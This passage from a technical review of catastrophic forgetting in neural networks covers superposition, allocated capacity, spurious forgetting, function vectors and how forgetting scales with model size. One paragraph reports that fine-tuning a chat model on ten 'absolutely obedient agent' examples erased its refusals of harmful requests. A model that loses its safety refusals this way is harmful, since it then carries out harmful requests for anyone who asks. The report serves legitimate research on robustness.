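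The clue is weak because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly perpendicular. With 768 entries, the angle between two of them typically differs from 90° by only about 2°, so a network with random weights could pass the same test. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that complete specialization is rare in practice, because different tasks often use the same features.

### Forgetting of the pretraining task

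If pretraining stores knowledge separably, that knowledge should survive fine-tuning on unrelated data. Ramasesh and colleagues checked this by testing their networks on the original ImageNet-21k categories before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning sets were CIFAR-10, whose photographs resemble the pretraining images, and SVHN, which consists of digits from photographs of house numbers.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy after pretraining | After CIFAR-10 | After SVHN | Share kept after SVHN |
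|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0 million | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% | 3% |
| Middle vision transformer | 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% | 21% |
| Largest vision transformer | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% | 63% |

After learning to recognize ten digits, the largest ResNet lost almost all of its ability to name thousands of kinds of object, and the largest vision transformer lost more than a third of its accuracy.

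These losses narrow the claim a good deal. The frontiers show that a pretrained network can learn a new task and keep it while learning another, but not that it keeps what it learned in pretraining, which is usually what people want to protect when they fine-tune a language model. If that knowledge were stored in directions that rarely interfere, much more of it should have survived training on the house numbers.

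The digits required more change than the photographs. The ResNet with 42.5 million parameters reached only 38% on SVHN with its pretrained layers frozen, compared with 90% when every weight could change. So performance on the pretraining task fell most where the existing features were least useful, which supports the suspicion that small weight changes explain some of the protection seen on CIFAR-10.

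The larger vision transformers kept a much greater share of their accuracy, as we would expect if separation improves with size. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the largest ResNet kept far less than the middle transformer despite having over three times as many parameters. The ResNet's greater overlap might explain the difference, but so might other differences in design and training.

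The test may also exaggerate the loss because it used the original output layer, which was trained on activations in their original positions. If fine-tuning moved those activations, the output layer could fail even though the network still represented the differences between the categories.

Ramasesh and colleagues' one experiment on language models was preliminary. They took transformers pretrained on web text, with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters excluding embeddings, and fine-tuned them on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on English Wikipedia for 10,000. The best combined accuracy at predicting the next token in the two datasets rose with size, but larger language models predict most text better, so this need not mean that they forgot less. Error also fell less steeply with size than it had in the image models, and the researchers measured overlap only in image models. Later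 work on language models has not all agreed. Harmon and colleagues list a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting worsened with size.

### Features, superposition and allocated capacity

To tell lost knowledge from knowledge that has merely moved, one needs a description of what a layer stores. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often describe it in terms of features. A feature is a pattern in the input that a layer represents, such as a curved edge in an image. On the usual assumption, each feature has its own direction, and the layer's activations are a sum:

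activations = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …

The number fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in the current input, and the vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer represents that feature. The assumption has good support, but not every feature fits it. Days of the week, for example, seem to need more than one dimension.

A layer with n numbers has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition. This is narrower than the superposed storage of early memory models, in which many items shared the same connections. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent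 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

Overlap does little harm when features are seldom active together, because they then rarely interfere with each other. A wide layer could also hold a great many features with only a little overlap between any two, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Whether storage is separable or superposed is therefore a matter of degree.

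In these toy networks, features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never did tended to lie on the same line, pointing opposite ways. If language models do the same, pretraining would place some unrelated subjects on the same line, because few texts involve both. This would do little harm until later training changed the weights that read one of them. That is speculation from networks with a handful of features, but it shows how a model could work very well after pretraining and still be easy to disrupt.

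Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, apply this description to forgetting. They measure how much of a layer each feature has to itself by its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including feature i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 between them each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. For three features spread evenly in a plane, the cosine between any two is −0.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

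Further training can rotate a feature vector or change its length. If it rotates towards another feature, both lose capacity. If it shrinks, which Masip and colleagues call fading, it loses capacity to any feature it overlaps. For example, if the first of the two features at cosine 0.5 shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the other's rises to 0.94.

Accuracy can also fall without any loss of capacity. A feature perpendicular to all the others keeps a capacity of 1 even if its vector shrinks by half, but a later layer tuned to the original length will read half the correct value. Doubling that layer's weight on the feature would fix this. Masip and colleagues call this a misaligned readout and distinguish it from lost capacity, which later layers cannot restore. Either a misaligned readout or lost capacity could have caused the largest ResNet's collapse on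 ImageNet-21k.

### Best and worst cases in a toy model

Masip and colleagues studied these changes in a model whose features are known in advance. One layer stores the feature vectors, and a readout vector w turns the layer's activations into a prediction for the current task. With squared error, a gradient step on the new task changes feature i by

change in φᵢ = s × average(e fᵢ) × w

where s and e are the step size and the error, as in the linear associator, and w is the new task's readout. The average is over the new task's examples.

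In the best case, the two tasks activate entirely different features. An old feature then has fᵢ = 0 in every new example, so its vector does not move, even if it overlaps with vectors the new task uses. But weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights a little at every step, can still make unused features fade. The new task's features can also rotate towards an old one and take some of its capacity.

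In the worst case derived from the formula, a feature is active in both tasks but has opposite implications for the answer. For example, a texture might be evidence for the correct answer in the old task and against it in the new one. The model then makes large errors on new-task examples containing that feature, and training on those errors pushes the feature's vector away from the position the old readout depends on.

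The experiments mostly agreed. Masip and colleagues stored 80 features in 20 dimensions and trained the model on five tasks in turn. They scored forgetting relative to performance just after training on each task, with 1 meaning complete loss. When tasks activated different features, the score was close to 0. When they activated all the same features, it was 0.33 if the features had opposite roles in the tasks and 0.21 if they had the same role. The highest score, 0.36, came when the old features were active but irrelevant to the new task. They suggest that training on the new task then does nothing to maintain those features.

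When the features kept the same role, a linear readout of the layer recovered almost all the lost performance, because the feature vectors had grown longer and the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly. Some of the loss remained when the roles were opposite, because the new task had rearranged the features in a way that a linear readout could not undo.

Forgetting also increased with the number of readouts. An update moves a feature vector along the readouts' directions, so five readouts in 20 dimensions leave only 15 perpendicular directions in which a feature can be safe. A wider layer would leave more, and Masip and colleagues suggest this may be why several studies have found less forgetting in wider networks. But Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu found that width made almost no difference to forgetting in image classifiers without pretraining, across a roughly tenfold range of parameter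 counts.

This account refines the separable-storage view. In the toy model, whether fine-tuning damages a feature depends first on whether the new task activates it and, if so, on the feature's direction. With text, the new task is unlikely to leave the old features inactive. A model trained on legal contracts and then on medical notes uses much of the same grammar and vocabulary for both, and the same words may have different continuations in each.

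Masip and colleagues also examined a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, split into five consecutive tasks of two classes each. The features of a real network are unknown, so they estimated them with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to find a common set of features in the copies of the model saved after each task. Accuracy on old tasks fell. The vectors of the most important features had shrunk, but the overlap among them had barely changed. When the researchers rebuilt the output weights to match the new vectors, accuracy recovered on the first task but only slightly on the others. Fading therefore seemed to contribute more to forgetting than overlap or misaligned readout did.

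When all five tasks shared one output layer, overlap contributed more to forgetting. Both experiments were small, and the list of features a crosscoder produces is approximate and can depend on how the crosscoder is trained. Still, the first experiment shows that a network can forget without a marked increase in overlap, so a low overlap score does not guarantee that knowledge is preserved.

### Weak and crowded features

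In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) examined whether overlapping features are forgotten first. They generated artificial data from 50 known features. One fixed random network turned each combination of features into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and another assigned it to one of 25 classes. A third network learned to classify the signals while compressing them through a narrow layer, which had five or nine numbers in the two versions described in most detail. It learned the tasks in sequence, each with its own features, and used replay throughout.

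Because they knew the features, Wasilewski and colleagues could feed in the signal for one feature alone and record the vector it produced. They called the vector's length the representation strength, R. They measured superposition, S, by projecting every other feature's vector onto that vector's direction and summing the squares. They then fitted an equation that used R, S and the time since the feature first appeared in training to predict how fast R would grow or shrink.

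Rarer features overlapped more, as in Elhage and colleagues' networks, but overlap did not always lead to forgetting. The vectors that shrank fastest were both weak and heavily overlapped. Strong vectors were fairly stable even when they overlapped heavily, and features became more stable over time.

This result fits well with allocated capacity. Written with these two quantities, Masip and colleagues' formula becomes

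C = R² / (R² + S)

With S = 1, a feature of strength 2 has a capacity of 0.8, and one of strength 0.5 has 0.2. The weak, crowded features that shrank fastest therefore had the least allocated capacity. Two models with equal overlap could forget very different amounts if one represented its features more strongly. Trace overlap would miss this difference because it does not change when all the activations of a class grow or shrink together.

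The study's findings are only a hypothesis for language models. Wasilewski and colleagues gave each task its own features, which is the best case in Masip and colleagues' model and unlike most text. They made all features equally rare, whereas some words and facts are far more common than others. They measured forgetting by how much vectors shrank, and did not establish how closely this tracks accuracy. The coefficients of the fitted equation also varied between runs, although the main pattern held. If the findings hold for language models, fine-tuning should first damage knowledge that the model represents weakly and in crowded directions. Testing this would require a reliable list of the model's features, which crosscoders can so far only approximate.

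## The view that the knowledge remains but is no longer reached

On the third view, much of the forgetting that researchers measure is a failure to use knowledge the model still has. If so, a better prompt, a little retraining or a small change to the weights should restore the old ability without the model having to relearn it from scratch.

### Task inference and the wording of the prompt

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan (2024) proposed the best-known version of this view in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. In their account, a language model in effect infers which task a prompt calls for and then applies the matching ability. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) summarize the hypothesis in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*. According to their summary, fine-tuning biases this inference towards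 tasks that resemble the new data, which suppresses older abilities without erasing them, and a different prompt can restore them.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the idea a mathematical form, which amounts to a sum over possible tasks:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

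Suppose a model answers trivia questions correctly 90% of the time when it treats the prompt as trivia, and 5% of the time when it treats the prompt as a medical exam. If fine-tuning lowers the probability that it treats the prompt as trivia from 0.95 to 0.30, its overall accuracy falls from about 86% to 31%, although its accuracy in each case is unchanged.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical multiple-choice questions with the correct option and an explanation. Exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while multiple-choice accuracy on the non-medical parts of MMLU rose slightly. When they tested the same facts in both formats, exact matches fell from 63.1% to 43.8% and multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the knowledge remains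 but does not establish it, because a weakened memory may be enough to recognize the right option but not to produce the answer unaided.

Chen and colleagues then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or had the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt restored the correct answer for 90.0% of the questions. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so most of these facts must still have been in the model. Some answers would probably have become correct again under any change of prompt, so the 90% figure is somewhat generous.

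In this sample, preventing the damage was harder than reversing it. Adding a KL penalty on Wikipedia passages during fine-tuning raised exact matches from 44.0% to 51.6%, preventing about a third of the loss. Ordinary next-token training on the same passages lowered exact matches to 32.9%. Unfamiliar replay text had similarly increased forgetting in Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment.

### Recovery of facts about invented people

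Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment that separates knowing a fact from being able to answer a question about it. They trained a language model from random weights in three stages:

- In pretraining, the model read statements about 100,000 invented people, with six facts about each, such as birthday, university and employer.
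- In Task 0, it learned to answer questions about the same people. This taught it the question format but no new facts.
- In Task 1, it learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people, so it had to learn new facts as well.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on Task 1. Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that so few steps had erased facts about 100,000 people. To check, they took copies of the model from throughout Task 1, retrained each copy for one pass over data on half of the Task 0 people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was still nearly 100% for the copy taken after 150 steps and 96% for the copy taken at the end of Task 1.

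Questions about one invented person contain almost no information about another, so the model could not have learned the tested facts from this brief training and must have retained them through Task 1. The comparison understates the recovery, because the 10% counts every answer whose first token was right, whereas the 96% counts only answers that match in full.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They distinguish underlying knowledge from task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. They describe performance as the sum of the two, but a product might fit their results better, since models with the knowledge but not the alignment gave almost no correct answers.

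The weight changes suggest how alignment could disappear so quickly. At the start of Task 1, the gradients for the two tasks pointed in opposite directions. The first 150 steps changed the weights within nearly the same space of directions that Task 0 had used. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as undoing the Task 0 alignment. Later steps used different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input.

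They also tested refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially refused every harmful request in the test. Training on ten examples that presented the model as an absolutely obedient agent reduced its safety score to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies because refusing is a single general behaviour, which ten examples might teach to a model that had never learned it.

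### Freezing the bottom layers

If changes in the bottom layers disrupt alignment, freezing those layers should protect it. Zheng and colleagues support this with a proof for a simplified network of linear layers, each of which adds its output to its input. When training changes every layer slightly, the changes accumulate from bottom to top, and the limit on the total shift grows with the number of layers. In the biography experiment, they froze the input embeddings along with the bottom layers and compared the result with other methods:

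| Method | Accuracy on Task 0 | Accuracy on Task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom eight layers | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing quadrupled old-task accuracy to 44% without using any old data. But brief retraining reached 96%, so freezing preserved access to fewer than half of the surviving facts. Freezing more layers slowed the learning of Task 1 and increased forgetting late in training.

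The benefit of freezing layers also varied with the task. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned eight tasks in turn, including question answering, code and mathematics, its average score was 47.4 with ordinary fine-tuning and 53.2 with the bottom three layers frozen. In the refusal experiment, freezing six layers cut the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 99.8% to 1.2%. But when the model learned a series of edited facts, freezing six layers lowered its success from 62.5% to 51.5%, while freezing one layer after the first task raised it to 70.9%. Freezing may therefore preserve old behaviour partly by keeping the model from learning new behaviour. It would also protect any knowledge stored in the frozen layers, so its benefit alone does not show that the model had kept its old knowledge but could no longer reach it.

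### How one shared shift can hide many facts

Brief retraining shows that the facts survived but not what had made them inaccessible. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a cause by studying facts that came back without any retraining on old data. They pretrained a transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as hometown, they gave half the possible answers to group A and the other half to group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

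Recall of the A facts collapsed to 12% before the model had learned the new ones. Yet for 86% of the A facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. As training on the new people continued, recall of A partly recovered and then slowly declined again. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily, without a collapse.

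To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a small model in which each fact has a key, the vector that looks it up:

key of fact i = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a direction common to all facts, eᵢ is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how similar the keys are. In the linear associator, training on b changed the output on a in proportion to a · b. The same rule applies here. Because the dot product of any two keys is close to α, training on the new facts moves the internal vectors of all the old facts by nearly the same amount in the same direction.

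Suppose that, for one fact from A, the correct answer scores 5, the best other answer in A's half scores 2, and the best answer in B's half scores 1. If the shared shift adds 6 to every answer in B's half, the best of those now scores 7, and the model chooses it. The correct answer still scores higher than every other answer in A's half, and subtracting the shift would make the model choose it again.

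The recovery depends on normalization, a step in transformers that rescales each internal vector to a standard length. As the shared shift grows, it takes up more of that length, and the part specific to each fact shrinks. This shrinking helps at first, because the new facts' specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, so further training reduces it. Other changes, which differ between old facts, keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

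To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues took the scores of the A facts and subtracted the average change since fine-tuning began. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B on text about invented people and tracked 422 facts that it already knew. Recall again collapsed, recovered and declined. In a separate run on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift stayed useful there because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer.

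For both kinds of new facts, removing the largest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random change of the same size restored none of it. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one did at the same accuracy on the new ones, which suggests that the edit did more than undo part of the fine-tuning. The only evidence from a pretrained model comes from this one, which has about a billion parameters.

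These results cast doubt on the definition in *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), which counts forgetting as spurious if the model's internal representations have moved less than a set distance, and true if they have moved further. A large shift shared by all facts can be reversible, while smaller changes specific to each fact can do lasting damage.

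### Instruction and function vectors

Another line of work looks for the internal signal that determines which task a model performs. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of testing the same knowledge. One measures whether the model completes "The capital city of Japan is" with "Tokyo", and the other whether it can follow an instruction to choose the right option from a list. After Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned six tasks in turn, accuracy on instructions fell by 10.2 points on average, while accuracy on completions rose by 1.9. Sun and colleagues object that the model had trained on instructions, so the two tests differ in more than the knowledge they require.

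Jiang and colleagues looked for the missing signal in attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer. They gave the model several correct examples of a task and recorded each head's average output. They then scrambled the answers in the examples, which usually made the model answer incorrectly, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. They measured the head's influence by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The instruction vector, which the later paper calls a function vector, is the sum of the average outputs of the ten most influential heads.

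Jiang and colleagues added the original model's vector for an old task to the fine-tuned model's internal activations. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, rose by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector for the newest task raised one score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that the old function was still present but that newer ones overshadowed it.

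The recovery is probably smaller than the gains suggest. Jiang and colleagues tried five layers and reported the best result. In the 2024 experiments, adding the vector also improved some scores in the original model, which had forgotten nothing, so part of the gain may be a boost that any model would get.

Worked examples in the prompt often made performance worse here, although they should also restore the task signal. After Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples. With five examples, it fell from 59.0 to 24.2, which is about chance. Jiang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that fine-tuning had distorted the link between examples and function vectors. But the result is also consistent with a real loss of the ability to learn from examples, and it contrasts with the 90% that Chen and colleagues recovered with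 four examples.

### HyperRepair

In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore general abilities after fine-tuning without changing the model's weights. They attached a small side network that reads the model's internal activations and adds a correction just before the output. A gate turns the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the fine-tuning domain.

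Training a separate side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so another network generates each one from a "fingerprint", the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned model and its base model on 150 general prompts. Tang and colleagues trained each generator on nine fine-tuned versions of a base model and tested it on three others from different domains.

Across six test models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the repair raised the average on 15 general benchmarks to 93.4% of the base models' average and kept 99.5% of the performance in the new domains. By the published scores, the unrepaired models already reached about 82% of the base average, so the repair closed a little over 60% of the gap. The side network adds about 0.13% to the parameter count and runs for every token the model produces. Generating the side network takes less than a minute on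 one A100 GPU, but requires first training nine source repairs and the generator.

HyperRepair is poor evidence that the old knowledge survived, though it is useful evidence about repair. Its side networks learned from labelled training questions for the same benchmarks, or close substitutes for them. Some scores ended higher than they were before fine-tuning. One Qwen model scored 51.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, before fine-tuning, 59.9% after it and 70.4% after the repair. But when fine-tuning on contract clauses cut Llama's MMLU score from 64.0% to 28.1%, the repair raised it only to 28.4%.

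Most of the improvement on Qwen did not depend on the fingerprints of what each model had lost. Using the same repair for every model lowered the average by only 2.2 points, against a total gain of about 7.

### What recovery proves

To prove that knowledge survived fine-tuning, a recovery procedure must bring back more information about the old answers than it supplied. Prompts, retraining and weight edits can each supply some of that information.

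A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't add knowledge to them, but it can reveal the answer or narrow the possible answers. The best control is to give the same prompt to a model with similar general training that never learned the old task. Researchers should also choose the prompt in advance and not tailor it to individual test questions. Chen and colleagues' four worked examples come close to this standard.

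Sun and colleagues used a much weaker test. For each forgotten question, they searched by computer for a meaningless string of text that would make the model answer correctly, and recovered over 90% of the answers. In one version, the search aimed directly at the correct answer. Choosing among three labels takes less than 1.6 bits of information, so a string selected for that question could easily supply the answer itself. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the task would show how many correct answers the search can force.

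In their other experiment, Sun and colleagues gave the model the opening of a correct explanation. The first 20% partly restored performance in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Full recovery on two language tasks took between 40% and 80% of the explanation, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that openings longer than 20% can reveal information about the task.

Relearning faster than a fresh model is weak evidence that the old knowledge remains, because general pretraining speeds up the learning of almost anything. A fair control is a model with the same general training that has never seen the old material. Zheng and colleagues' design is stronger than both this control and Hetherington and Seidenberg's comparison with new sums, because it retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others that cannot be inferred from them.

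Edits to weights or activations need the most controls, because an edit can add an ability as well as uncover one. The edit should be designed without using the old answers, and it should outperform a random edit of the same size. Applying it to the original model shows whether it improves performance in general. Comparing models at equal new-task accuracy shows whether it merely reverses the fine-tuning. Removing a LoRA adapter, for example, restores the original model exactly but does not show what the adapted model could still have recalled. Palit and colleagues' edit of OLMo passes the random-edit and equal-accuracy tests, while HyperRepair used labelled answers from the start.

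A failed recovery proves little in any of these cases, since another prompt or edit might have worked.

### Consequences for the other two views

If fine-tuning blocks access to knowledge rather than erasing it, a drop on a benchmark overstates how much information the model has lost. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the model stopped answering about 90% of the old questions, but brief retraining could recover all but about 4% of the facts. Interpreting the drop as a sign that the model had run out of capacity would have overestimated the lost knowledge more than twentyfold.

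However, a failure to reach stored knowledge cannot explain every loss. The small model that Marek and colleagues trained on English and Spanish together had never performed well in both languages, so there was no earlier performance for a better prompt to restore.

The raw drop also overstates how much the stored facts overlap. In Palit and colleagues' model, the collapse came from what all the keys had in common, while the differences between the old facts stayed largely intact. The access view and the overlap view therefore share a mechanism, the dot product, which can make one memory disturb another or make a whole set of memories unreachable at once. The loss of access to a whole set is much easier to reverse.

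Replay affects the two kinds of damage differently. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the 128 old facts in their small model, recall of the other facts rose from 17% to 50% at the lowest point, but only from 54% to 62% at the end of training. Replaying a few facts can keep many others accessible, but it does little to prevent slow erosion. Two models with the same drop in accuracy may have lost very different amounts of knowledge, so a fair comparison requires scores from before and after an attempt at recovery.

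## Whether larger models forget less

Both the capacity view and the separable-storage view predict that larger models forget less. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found this in pretrained image classifiers, and Marek and colleagues found it in small language models that started from the same loss. Other studies of language models have contradicted this result, and one found that forgetting grew with size. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured forgetting differently and kept different things equal between models.

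### Loss on earlier text

In an early experiment, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (*Memorization Without Overfitting*, 2022) trained transformers with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens. Partway through, they trained a model once on a batch of held-out text, then resumed normal training and tracked how often the model's top prediction for the next token in that batch was still correct. The share of correct predictions fell quickly and then levelled off. Its lowest point, which they call the forgetting baseline, rose steadily with model size.

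This is weak evidence about fine-tuning. The batch came from the same collection as the other training text, so the model never had to learn a different kind of text, and Tirumala and colleagues distinguish their setup from catastrophic forgetting. The baseline also counts tokens that a model could have predicted without seeing the batch, and larger models predict more of those. Even within these runs, the result depends on how forgetting is measured. In many runs, the loss on the batch kept rising after the share of correct predictions had levelled off.

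In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the fine-tuning text differs from the pretraining text. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on about 100 tokens of web text per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model separately on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and scientific papers. For each kind, they tried five amounts of new text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and mixed in five shares of pretraining text, from none to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. From each run, they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text of the new kind and measured how much the loss on pretraining text had risen.

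One formula fitted the results well:

rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens available, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text. For scientific papers, A = 1523, B = 544, E = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30.

Suppose the smallest model trains on 30 million tokens of scientific papers with no pretraining text mixed in. The part of the formula that depends on size is then

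1523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 1523 × 175 / 430,000 ≈ 0.62

For the largest model, the denominator is about 5.5 million and the result is 0.05. Adding E gives a total rise of 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. D and N must be raw counts, because entering them in millions, as 30 and 41, would give an absurd rise of about 270. Bethune and colleagues do not name the unit of loss, but it is presumably the nat, since training software normally uses natural logarithms.

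Doubling the model's size cuts the size-dependent part by 40%, while doubling the amount of new text raises it by 23%. For the other kinds of text, α ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, so doubling the model's size cuts that part by 20% to 43%.

The constant E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 for nearly every kind of text, does not shrink as models get larger. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended with very small steps, and fine-tuning used larger ones, which undoes some of the final improvement even if the text stays the same. If they are right, more than half of the predicted rise in the largest model has little to do with the scientific papers.

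In the formula, replay with 1% of pretraining text reduces the size-dependent part as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. The term 1 + Bp becomes 6.44, which divides that part by 6.44^0.74, or about 4. It falls from 0.62 to 0.16 in the smallest model and from 0.05 to 0.01 in the largest. The reduction depends on the new text. By the fitted constants, 1% of replay divides the size-dependent part by about 2 for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text, and by about 28 for a set of mathematics problems, which is unlike it.

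Bethune and colleagues suggest that capacity explains these results, because a small model has to divide its parameters between the old text and the new, while a large one can learn the new text and keep most of what it knew. But replay reduced forgetting without adding parameters, and it barely changed how well the models learned the new text. It also took very little old text. In one run with 1% replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens when it reached its best loss on the new text. With 5% replay, the most they tried, the formula gives the smallest model a size-dependent rise of 0.05, the same as the largest model without replay. A shortage of capacity could therefore explain less than a tenth of the original rise of 0.62.

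The learning rate complicates the comparison between sizes. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model at one thirtieth of its highest pretraining rate, which was lower for the two largest models than for the other three. Lower rates alone reduce forgetting, but one of their tests suggests that this is not the main reason the larger models forgot less. They fitted the formula only to models of up to 334 million parameters, which all had the same learning rate, and it predicted the loss of the two larger models with an average error of 0.83%. If size had made no difference among the smaller models, the formula would have predicted far too much forgetting in the larger ones. However, 0.83% of a loss of 3 nats is 0.025 nats, and the size-dependent rises in the two largest models were only about 0.05 to 0.08 nats for scientific papers, so the lower learning rate could account for part of the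 decline in forgetting in those models.

When Bethune and colleagues converted the rise in loss into lost pretraining, the smaller models lost up to 80% of their progress and the larger ones much less. But the larger models lost more hours of computing time, because pretraining them takes far more of it.

### Scores near the level of guessing

The main evidence that forgetting grows with model size comes from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned model with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters, on five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. They used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for every size.

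Luo and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in score divided by the starting score, averaged over the tests and the five stages of training. On MMLU, forgetting rose with each increase in model size, from 9.5% to 10.7%, 14.6% and 18.4%. On reading comprehension, it rose from 18.0% in the smallest model to 26.8% in the largest, though it was slightly higher at 3 billion parameters than in the largest model. Two sizes of another model, mT0, showed the same pattern.

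Their explanation is that the larger models started higher and all sizes ended at about the same level. On MMLU, that level was close to guessing, which gives 25% on questions with four options. The smallest model started only 2.2 points above it, so its score had little room to fall.

The reading questions also have four options, but scores on them started well above 25%, so the share of each model's advantage over guessing that disappeared can be measured. The last column below shows this share, calculated from the published scores before the first task and after the last.

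| BLOOMZ model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Reading before | Reading after | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 27.3% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 42.7% | 30.1% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 31.4% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 48.8% | 33.1% | 66% |

By this measure, the largest model forgot the least. On the six reasoning tests, where guessing would score about 37% on average, the share lost ranged from 29% to 50% with no steady trend. The reported increase in forgetting therefore depends on dividing by a starting score that includes lucky guesses, which makes a weak model's losses look small.

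A comparison at a single size also supports Luo and colleagues' explanation. At 7.1 billion parameters, BLOOM started at 38.3% on reading and forgot 12.0%, while BLOOMZ, its instruction-tuned version, started at 48.8% and forgot 26.8%. Starting score, rather than size, can explain why BLOOMZ forgot more. Starting score does not explain every result, though. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, started slightly higher than LLaMA on MMLU but forgot about half as much.

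After training, the final scores of the 3-billion and 7.1-billion-parameter versions of BLOOMZ were within 1.7 points of each other on each of the five new tasks, so greater learning does not explain why the larger models forgot more.

### The trade-off between old and new tasks

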